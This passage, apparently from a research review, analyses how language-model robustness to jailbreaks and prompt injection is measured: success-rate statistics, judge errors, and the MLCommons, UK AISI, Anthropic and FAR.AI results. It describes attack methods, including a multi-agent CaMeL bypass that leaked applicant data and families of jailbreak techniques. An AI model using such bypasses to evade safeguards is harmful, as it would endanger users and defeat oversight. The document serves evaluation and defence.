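Sources differ on how much usefulness such designs lose. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while the agent completes a comparable share of its tasks. Nasr and colleagues write that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Both can be true, because the loss depends on the task. For example, "Do everything on the to-do list in this document" is hard for CaMeL because nobody can write the plan before reading the list.

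Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios, where the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything. That is a good reason, but five of them also helped invent CaMeL, so an attack by outsiders would be more convincing.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way around the guarantee when several agents work together. They asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The first agent and the coordinator both treated an instruction planted in the database as data. The coordinator then included the instruction in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had kept to its own guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues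 argue that, under mild assumptions, any system of several such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

The researchers propose sending trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The separate channels made agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. CaMeL ran without any security policies, so the figures show only the effect of separating plan from data. The 0.2% also looks close to perfect, even though a purpose-built attack had already broken that system.

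Control-flow integrity may suit a standard better than an attack success rate. An auditor can trace whether outside text ever reaches a model that writes a plan, without guessing what future attacks will look like. But the auditor would have to trace it through the whole system, because each of the three agents in that experiment would have passed if checked alone.

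## What an attack success rate or a clean test result proves

An auditor can trace the flow of information only in a system designed for it. For most chatbots and agents, the evidence of safety comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to find weaknesses. The testers report an attack success rate, or a clean result if no attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when it makes sense to compare two success rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result can show.

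### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the test must measure those quantities (measurement validity). They explain these conditions with an example similar to this one. Suppose doctors report that 65% of patients survived on a new drug and 40% on the old one, but they counted survivors after two years for the new drug and after three for the old one. These figures can't show which drug is better, however many patients took part. To check either condition for an attack success rate, a reader needs to know what counts as a success, which kinds of harmful request the test represents, and what the attacker may do.

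One published comparison of two jailbreak methods measured success differently for each, so the two rates aren't comparable. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to the model Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request. They generated one answer per request for GCG. Their own method varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, and produced eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A program then picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the request counted as a success if that answer was harmful. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests that worked at least once in 392 attempts, while the 31% is the share that worked in a single attempt.

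### How repeated attempts change the rate

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But the average success rate is also 1% if one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, and in that case repeating a request doesn't help the attacker.

| Attempts per request | Every request works 1% of the time | One request in 100 always works |
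|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

Nobody can convert a single-attempt average into the share of requests that would work at least once in 100 attempts without knowing how success varies between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found such variation when they repeated the experiment by Huang and colleagues on two Llama 2 models at different temperatures, a setting that makes a model's answers more or less random. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. Some requests had become less likely to work, while others had gone from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough if the attacker can keep trying.

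Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. An earlier study by Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of sending each plain request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best jailbreak on 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of them worked at least once. They used a different automated judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model.

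The right number of attempts depends on the threat model, since some attackers can practise on their own accounts and others get only one chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) includes the number of attempts, N, in the attack success rate, written ASR@N, and estimates the rate for a large N from a few attempts per request. A standard could require this notation or the cost of a successful attack, which the research group FAR.AI has estimated.

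### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

A success rate also depends on whether the requests were harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy and found that one clearly broke it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would have looked unsafe mainly for answering requests that the policy didn't clearly prohibit.

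Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. If a model fails more often on fraud than on hate speech, the fraud requests may have been easier to get past its safeguards.

Testers usually let another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, since people can't read tens of thousands of answers. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the tester will report

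$$\text{reported rate} = t\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Two equally vulnerable systems can get different attack success rates because the judge makes different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For one system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the reported rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. With a rule-based judge, one jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

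Repeated attempts increase the effect of judging errors on the attack success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and the tester counts a request as a success when any of 100 answers is flagged, a model that never gives a harmful answer will get an attack success rate of about 63%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that such errors are common. People checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four open models. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, apparently by mistake). On a balanced selection of these answers, other automated judges did little better than chance. They would probably do better on an ordinary mix, which would include plain refusals that any judge recognises. But an attack success rate counts only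 flagged answers, so a judge's accuracy on those matters more than its accuracy on an ordinary mix.

The paper recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If the reported rate is 60% and people confirm half of a sample of the flagged answers, the corrected rate is 30%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the judge missed.

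### No successes in a thousand attempts

A clean result is easiest to interpret when the attempts are a random sample. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attempts independently from a large collection and none succeeds. If the true success rate in the collection is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^1000. It equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

If all 1,000 attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.3%, because a clean result would have been less than 5% likely at any higher rate. The usual shortcut for calculating this limit is to divide three by the number of attempts. This limit still allows up to 3,000 successes in a million attempts of the same kind.

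The upper limit is higher if the attempts resemble each other. Test writers often produce many versions of each request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. If the 1,000 attempts consist of 40 requests in 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The attempts count as about 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1%.

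What a result proves also depends on what the tester counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company generated five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't publish how many were harmful. Kaur points out that a reader therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

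### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result could shift belief between two hypotheses, elevated risk and acceptable risk, within a given testing budget. A regulator can use it to judge how far to change his mind about a model, which he can't do with an upper limit. Evidence of danger and reassuring evidence have separate ceilings. In a test with a fixed list of prompts, a clean result is the most reassuring one possible. But if a dangerous model would pass almost as often as a safe one, even a clean result can't shift belief much.

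For any result r, divide its probability under elevated risk (H₁) by its probability under acceptable risk (H₀). This gives the likelihood ratio Λ(r), by which the regulator multiplies his odds that the model is dangerous. The ceiling on reassurance is

$$\mathrm{Ceil}^{-} = \max_{r:\,\Lambda(r)\le 1} \big|\log_2 \Lambda(r)\big|, \qquad \Lambda(r) = \frac{P(r \mid H_1)}{P(r \mid H_0)}.$$

The unit is the bit, and one bit of reassurance halves the odds. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to a share u of prompts and an acceptable one to a smaller share s, a clean result on n independent prompts has the ratio

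$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-u}{1-s}\right)^{n}.$$

AdvBench is a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. A regulator might start out thinking that a model is as likely to be dangerous as not. If a dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the likelihood ratio Λ₀ is 0.07, and a clean result on AdvBench lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. The developer can't strengthen this evidence by presenting the same results differently, and needs more prompts or a test that detects the harm more reliably.

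The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If he starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, he should require a Λ₀ of at most 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the dangerous rate, Kaur's formula gives 915 clean prompts for a dangerous rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

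Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and the rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure provides 2.8. Both results point towards safety here, because a dangerous model would have failed about five times. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain harmful answer at all, one confirmed failure proves that it can, while a clean result leaves the question open.

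### Eight test suites and rare harms

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight well-known test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. The table shows the chance that a model with a given true harm rate would pass with no failures.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts (AdvBench) | 2,100 prompts (largest suite) | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
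| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

A clean result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed at least once. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to meet this condition for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000, AdvBench's 520 prompts would produce a failure in only about one test out of 200, so the suite would have to be more than 500 times as long.

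Rare failures matter most where a single one could be catastrophic, such as usable help with a biological weapon. Hardly anyone has measured the rates for such harms, so Kaur doesn't claim that they are below about 1.4 in 100,000. But if they are, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts wouldn't halve the odds of danger. Kaur wants developers to admit this and rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building longer lists of prompts.

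Comparing two models takes more prompts than ruling out a high harm rate. Developers often claim that a new model produces half as many harmful answers as the old one. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, a test with AdvBench would detect the improvement only 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the harm rates, so it is less empirical than the word "audit" suggests. One suite, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures show what conclusions tests of these sizes could support, even if every prompt were well chosen.

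### When the attacker chooses the attempts

A tester can use a random sample to put an upper limit on the attack success rate, but only for the collection of messages the sample came from. Suppose a collection contains a million messages, of which 100 get past a model's safeguards. A random test of 1,000 of them will find no successful attacks about 90% of the time. The tester then reports an upper limit of 0.3%, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.01%. But an attacker needs only one of the 100. The test puts a limit on the average chance of success across the collection, whereas the attacker looks for the message most likely to succeed among all those he could write.

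In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), hand-written prompt injections against agents that operate a web browser succeeded in 0 of 140 attempts. If those attempts were a random sample, the upper limit on the true success rate would be 2.1%. On the same model, attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded up to 100% of the time in another benchmark. That benchmark covered coding instead of browsing, so part of the gap may come from the task. Even so, the 140 failed attempts were not evidence that the model would resist other kinds of attackers.

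A test can miss how people use a model even when no clever attacker is involved. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages, by two measures. But most of the messages were ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show whether the suites resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

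To cover adaptive testing, Kaur treats a whole campaign as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each on the reply to the last, that is one trial, not a hundred. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign then contributes

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits.}$$

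Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against a dangerous model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and against an acceptable one with probability q₀ = 0.1. If the campaign fails, the probability that the tested model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower it as much, if dangerous models produce harm on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, a failed campaign lowers the probability only to 40%, because the campaign would beat most acceptable models too. Testers can estimate q₁ by running the same campaign against a model known to have the weakness. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

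This improves on counting prompts because it gives credit for skilled attackers and requires evidence of their skill, but it only partly solves the problem. The values of q₁ and q₀ here are illustrative, and q₀ is hard to measure for jailbreaks because that requires a model known to be acceptably robust. It isn't obvious where to find one, since Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of the defences they tested. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit for q₀, which may understate the strength of the evidence but won't overstate it.

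Repeated campaigns also have to be independent. Red teams read the same papers, so five of them may overlook the same attack. Kaur notes that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. q₁ covers only the techniques the testers had at the time, so a failed campaign doesn't show that later attacks will fail.

### Can anyone repeat the test?

An international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence on red-teaming for governments. Its *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have little access or few resources, so finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. The report also cites research that questions whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. The outcome can depend on who is in the team, what instructions they get,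 how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes misses them.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how an attacker's instructions affect its success rate. They adapted the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. When the instructions named physical harm in general, attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time. When they named one particular poison, the rate was 5.3%, probably because the model recognised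 such requests more easily.

The result for examples is weaker evidence than the result for the named harm, because the five original exercises also differed in other ways. The study relied on a single automated judge and didn't test human attackers. Even so, changing the named harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model. Feffer and colleagues call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable", and say an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody told the team to look for.

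Outsiders often can't repeat a test because the model or the attacks are unavailable. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reviewed recent red-teaming of agents that operate a computer and found that every published headline success rate above 25% came from a model that was no longer accessible, depended on unreleased attack texts, or both.

Developers' own reports have similar gaps. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes many campaigns for taking place in private and ending in a terse summary. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), companies usually publish scores and selected examples, but not enough for an independent researcher to repeat the evaluation. It cites Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, where outside bodies had evaluated the model but key parts of the risk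 report remained redacted. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak is useful to attackers. But developers could give the attack texts to a regulator or an accredited laboratory in confidence.

### What a test report has to state

Publishing more would often cost developers little. Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading models and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. Kaur's template and the advice of Chouldechova and colleagues and Feffer and colleagues go beyond the basic questions about a system's version and settings and the effort spent on attacking it. A usable report would also state:

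- which safeguards were switched on
- the harm in question, what counted as a success and how the testers chose the requests
- the attackers' instructions, skills, tools and access
- the number of successes and trials, what counted as one trial, and how many attempts each request allowed
- the judge's error rates on this system and this kind of attack, based on a sample that people checked
- for a clean result from sampled attempts, the upper limit and the collection it applies to
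- for a clean result from an adaptive campaign, how often the same procedure succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable
- who holds the attack texts and can repeat the test.

A developer might now report only that testers observed no harmful outputs. To make the result usable, the developer could state that three outside teams each spent a week on 40 requests about one named harm, knew how the safeguards worked, and got no answer that met the written definition of success. The developer would also state that people had checked the answers, and that similar teams had broken an older model in nine out of ten campaigns. The report still wouldn't prove a minimum level of robustness, but a regulator could tell what sort of attacker the system had withstood.

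## Published measures of how hard a language model is to jailbreak

Four organisations publish figures that outsiders can use to compare how well language models resist attack, each in a different unit. MLCommons measures how far a model's safety score drops under a fixed set of attacks, and Gray Swan measures how often attackers succeed within 15 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute counts the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model, and FAR.AI estimates how much money an attacker would spend. Because these measures are based on different kinds of attacker, a model can score well on one and poorly on another.

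### A fixed set of attacks

In October 2025, the industry association MLCommons published a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. Testers first send a model 1,200 plain requests in twelve categories, such as hate, privacy and violent crime, and another language model judges whether each answer is acceptable. They then rewrite every request using each of a set of known tactics, such as role play or encoding, and the same judge assesses the new answers. The benchmark's measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of acceptable answers to the plain requests minus the share of acceptable answers to the rewritten ones.

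*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 39 text models. On average, the share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Every model did worse, and 35 dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale.

A gap can be small because the safeguards are weak even without an attack. The models already did badly on plain requests for sexual content, so that category had the smallest gap of the twelve, 6.41 points, but also the lowest score under attack. The grades are also relative to a reference model. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades a model "Good" if it gives unacceptable answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of requests.

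The gap is also an average over tactics. The two most effective tactics lowered scores a lot and the least effective barely lowered them, so adding weak tactics to the test would shrink the gap. Similarly, adding more printed photographs to a test of a face-recognition system would lower the attacks' average success rate.

The judge's errors are a bigger problem. On 921 test items rewritten with the attack tactics, it accepted 17.1% of the bad answers and flagged 29.7% of the good ones. It must raise fewer false alarms on plain requests, because at that rate even a perfect model would score only about 70%, and the average was almost 80%. If the judge is less accurate under attack, its errors account for some of the measured gap. Under attack it flagged 39.9% of answers, which implies that about 19% were actually bad after correcting for its errors. Without attacks it flagged 20.1%, and the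 true rate could be anywhere from zero, if all of these were false alarms, to about 20%, if none were. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 19 points. A gap of zero is unlikely, given how well such tactics work in other tests, but the judge is too inaccurate to justify reporting the gap as 19.81 points.

MLCommons warns that the judge isn't yet accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. A more accurate version 1.0 was due in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In June MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft release, and version 1.0 doesn't seem to have appeared since.

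### Success within 15 attempts

Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks covers prompt injection, which doesn't measure how hard it is for a user to get dangerous help. iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Many published success rates lack a counting rule like this 15-attack limit.

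A buyer still has to guess the success rate of attackers who can try more than 15 times. Even if attackers learn nothing from their failures, when the success rate is 2.3% within 15 attempts, it could be anywhere from 2.3% to about 14% within 100.

The result also depends on whether the attacker learns from failed attempts, and Gray Swan (2026) doesn't explain this in its launch statement. The company says it draws on automated attacks and a community of more than 23,000 people who attack models in its contests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an earlier contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and none of the models withstood them all. If the tracker mostly replays attacks that worked on older models, it will make new models look safer than they are. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on a different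 model, only 12% worked.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lets its red team adapt its attacks and records how long the team takes to find a universal jailbreak. This is a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers across a range of requests, with answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI says it has found one for every system it has tested.

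In two tests on biological misuse, with systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and over seven hours to jailbreak the second. The first had a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new attack. Protection also depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

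Expert time is the most realistic of the four measures because skilled attackers change their approach when something fails. But each published time seems to come from a single search, and how long one search takes depends heavily on luck. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, a single result of seven hours would be compatible with an average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. UK AISI's explanation of why the second system took longer is better evidence of progress than the two times alone.

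A figure for the hours needed to jailbreak a model should come with a date, like the points for attacks on face recognition, because an attack takes less effort once somebody has published it. It should also come with a description of the attackers, because experts differ in skill and get faster with practice.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's experience with one safeguard shows that the measured effort needed to jailbreak a model can rise a great deal before somebody succeeds. The safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, consists of two filters that work alongside the model. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. To train the filters, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and a language model turns the list into a large number of examples.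 Many of these are disguised the way an attacker might disguise them.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first tested a prototype of their jailbreak filters by having 183 people attack it for more than 3,000 hours in total, for a reward of up to $15,000. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody managed it. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to be practical. The team then built a version that increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with the filters and 86% without them. The "thousands of hours of red teaming" in the paper's subtitle were spent on the prototype, not this later version.

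In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the new version. In about a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with it and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four participants got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic nevertheless introduced the filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and attackers kept finding ways past the strongest safeguards. UK AISI reports that its 2025 tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 it presented an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Constitutional Classifiers. The filters flag many of the attack's messages while it searches for a jailbreak, so a provider that monitors accounts may be able to stop it.

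The filters still seem to have been useful. UK AISI attributes the progress on preventing biological misuse to extra layers of this kind. But a regulator shouldn't treat the thousands of hours as a measure of protection, because most of them were spent by people who made no progress, and UK AISI's specialists needed only about seven hours to break one of the better systems they tested.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations

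In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which expresses robustness in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* how the group calculates its figures. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 embed the harmful request in other text, such as a story. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a false claim of authority, 17 change its form, for example by encoding it, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

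Each attack combines a technique that carries the request, any selection of the additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

The test covers five domains of threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 harmful requests in each. The team first tries every combination on eight requests per domain. If at least four succeed, it tries 24 others, and if at least half of those succeed, it tries all 72. A combination that works on at least 54 of the 72 requests (three quarters) counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain.

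| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Published cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but picks combinations at random. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations worked, compared with three out of four of the expert's combinations. The expert didn't tailor those combinations to any model, so a skilled attacker who did might do better.

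The three-quarters threshold is stricter than it looks. Members of the FAR.AI team checked 600 answers and found that the automated judges had counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At those rates, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, too low to count as universal. A combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to average 75%.

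In biology the judges missed a third of the successful attacks, so even a perfect jailbreak would average only 67%. The judges probably miss fewer when an attack produces full, detailed answers, since ten of the expert's combinations reached the threshold in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Even so, their errors may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but argue the errors don't change the comparison between models.

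The threshold also hides partial failures. A combination that works on 50 of the 72 requests doesn't count, although an attacker might need only one of those 50 answers.

### From attempts to dollars

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is a simple average. The team divided what it had spent on random search by the 63 jailbreaks it found, so it must have spent about $3,650. A real attacker can stop after the first one, so Timm and colleagues also make a second estimate:

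$$\text{cost} = \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per combination} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{redundancy factor}.$$

It assumes an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests and then confirms the survivors on a total of 103. The 103 comes from a standard formula for sample sizes. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a combination that works only 75% of the time, and an 80% chance of recognising one that works 85% of the time:

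$$\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 102.6.$$

The estimate for Grok 4.5 in the chemical domain is $102. Timm and colleagues don't give the price per attempt, but most of the estimate can be reconstructed.

1. Without screening, every combination takes 103 attempts and the estimate is $719. Screening cuts this to $102, or 14%, which means about 14.6 attempts per combination.
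2. Eight of these are for screening. The other 6.6 are an average over all combinations, and a survivor needs 95 more attempts, so about 7% of combinations must survive.
3. The random search included at least 40,000 attempts and cost about $3,650, so an attempt cost about nine cents at most.
4. At nine cents, $102 pays for about 1,130 attempts, enough for roughly 78 combinations. This figure already includes the redundancy factor.

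The redundancy factor raises the estimated cost when the successful combinations of techniques resemble each other. The overlap between two combinations is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to all combinations. Suppose ten combinations work equally well and the overlap between any two is 0.6. They count as 100 / (10 + 90 × 0.6), or about 1.6 separate jailbreaks, so the estimated cost rises by a factor of 6.4.

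This correction is hard to justify for the modeled attacker. If ten of a thousand combinations work and he tries the thousand in random order, he will need about 91 tries on average to find one that works, whether or not the ten are alike. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix. The correction would make more sense as a separate measure of how easily a developer could repair the language model.

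The choice between the two estimates also affects which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as the weakest domain for Grok 4.5, at $24, apparently using the simple average. In the second estimate, the cost for cyber is $206, which is higher than for the chemical, explosive, or radiological and nuclear domains. FAR.AI also says in the post that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5.

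### A lower limit when nothing works

No attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the team had no measured cost per success. It instead started from the usual upper limit on the success rate when 1,000 random combinations produce no successes, which is about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would need to try 334 combinations on average. With 103 attempts per combination, that is about 34,400 attempts, and the published $14,200 would correspond to about 41 cents per attempt.

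Timm and colleagues are "95% confident" that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but their calculation gives an average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100. The $14,200 figure also rises with the amount of testing. It would have doubled for the same model if the team had tried 2,000 random combinations without success.

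The $14,200 also seems too high by the report's own formula. Timm and colleagues give the same figure whether or not the attacker screens combinations. But if hardly any combinations survive screening, an attacker who screens makes eight attempts on most combinations instead of 103, so his limit should be closer to $1,100. The report also gives $14,200 for Grok 4.5 in biology, but at nine cents per attempt, that limit should be about $3,100 without screening and less with it.

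None of this changes the ranking, which stayed the same each time Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions. Zero successes in 1,500 is also clearly better than 448. The claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold is less certain. With screening for every model, the costs would be $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where it failed and about $1,100 for the two strongest models, roughly five to eleven times as much. The true difference may be much larger, because $1,100 is a lower limit.

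### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also uses these attacks to define a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. FAR.AI asks developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets operational help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. Some developers already use the necessary defences, such as input and output filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

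When a model fails, the tester can demonstrate the weakness and the developer can reproduce it. The judges wrongly flag very few answers, so they could hardly produce 54 false successes out of 72. The attack techniques are mostly public and competitors have blocked them, so the developer can't blame an exotic attack either.

A pass is much weaker evidence, because it means only that 1,500 of more than 100 million combinations failed, and none of those had been adapted to the model. FAR.AI left out attacks that search for a weakness in a particular system because they would cost too much to run at this scale, but it acknowledges that they can work especially well on the most robust models.

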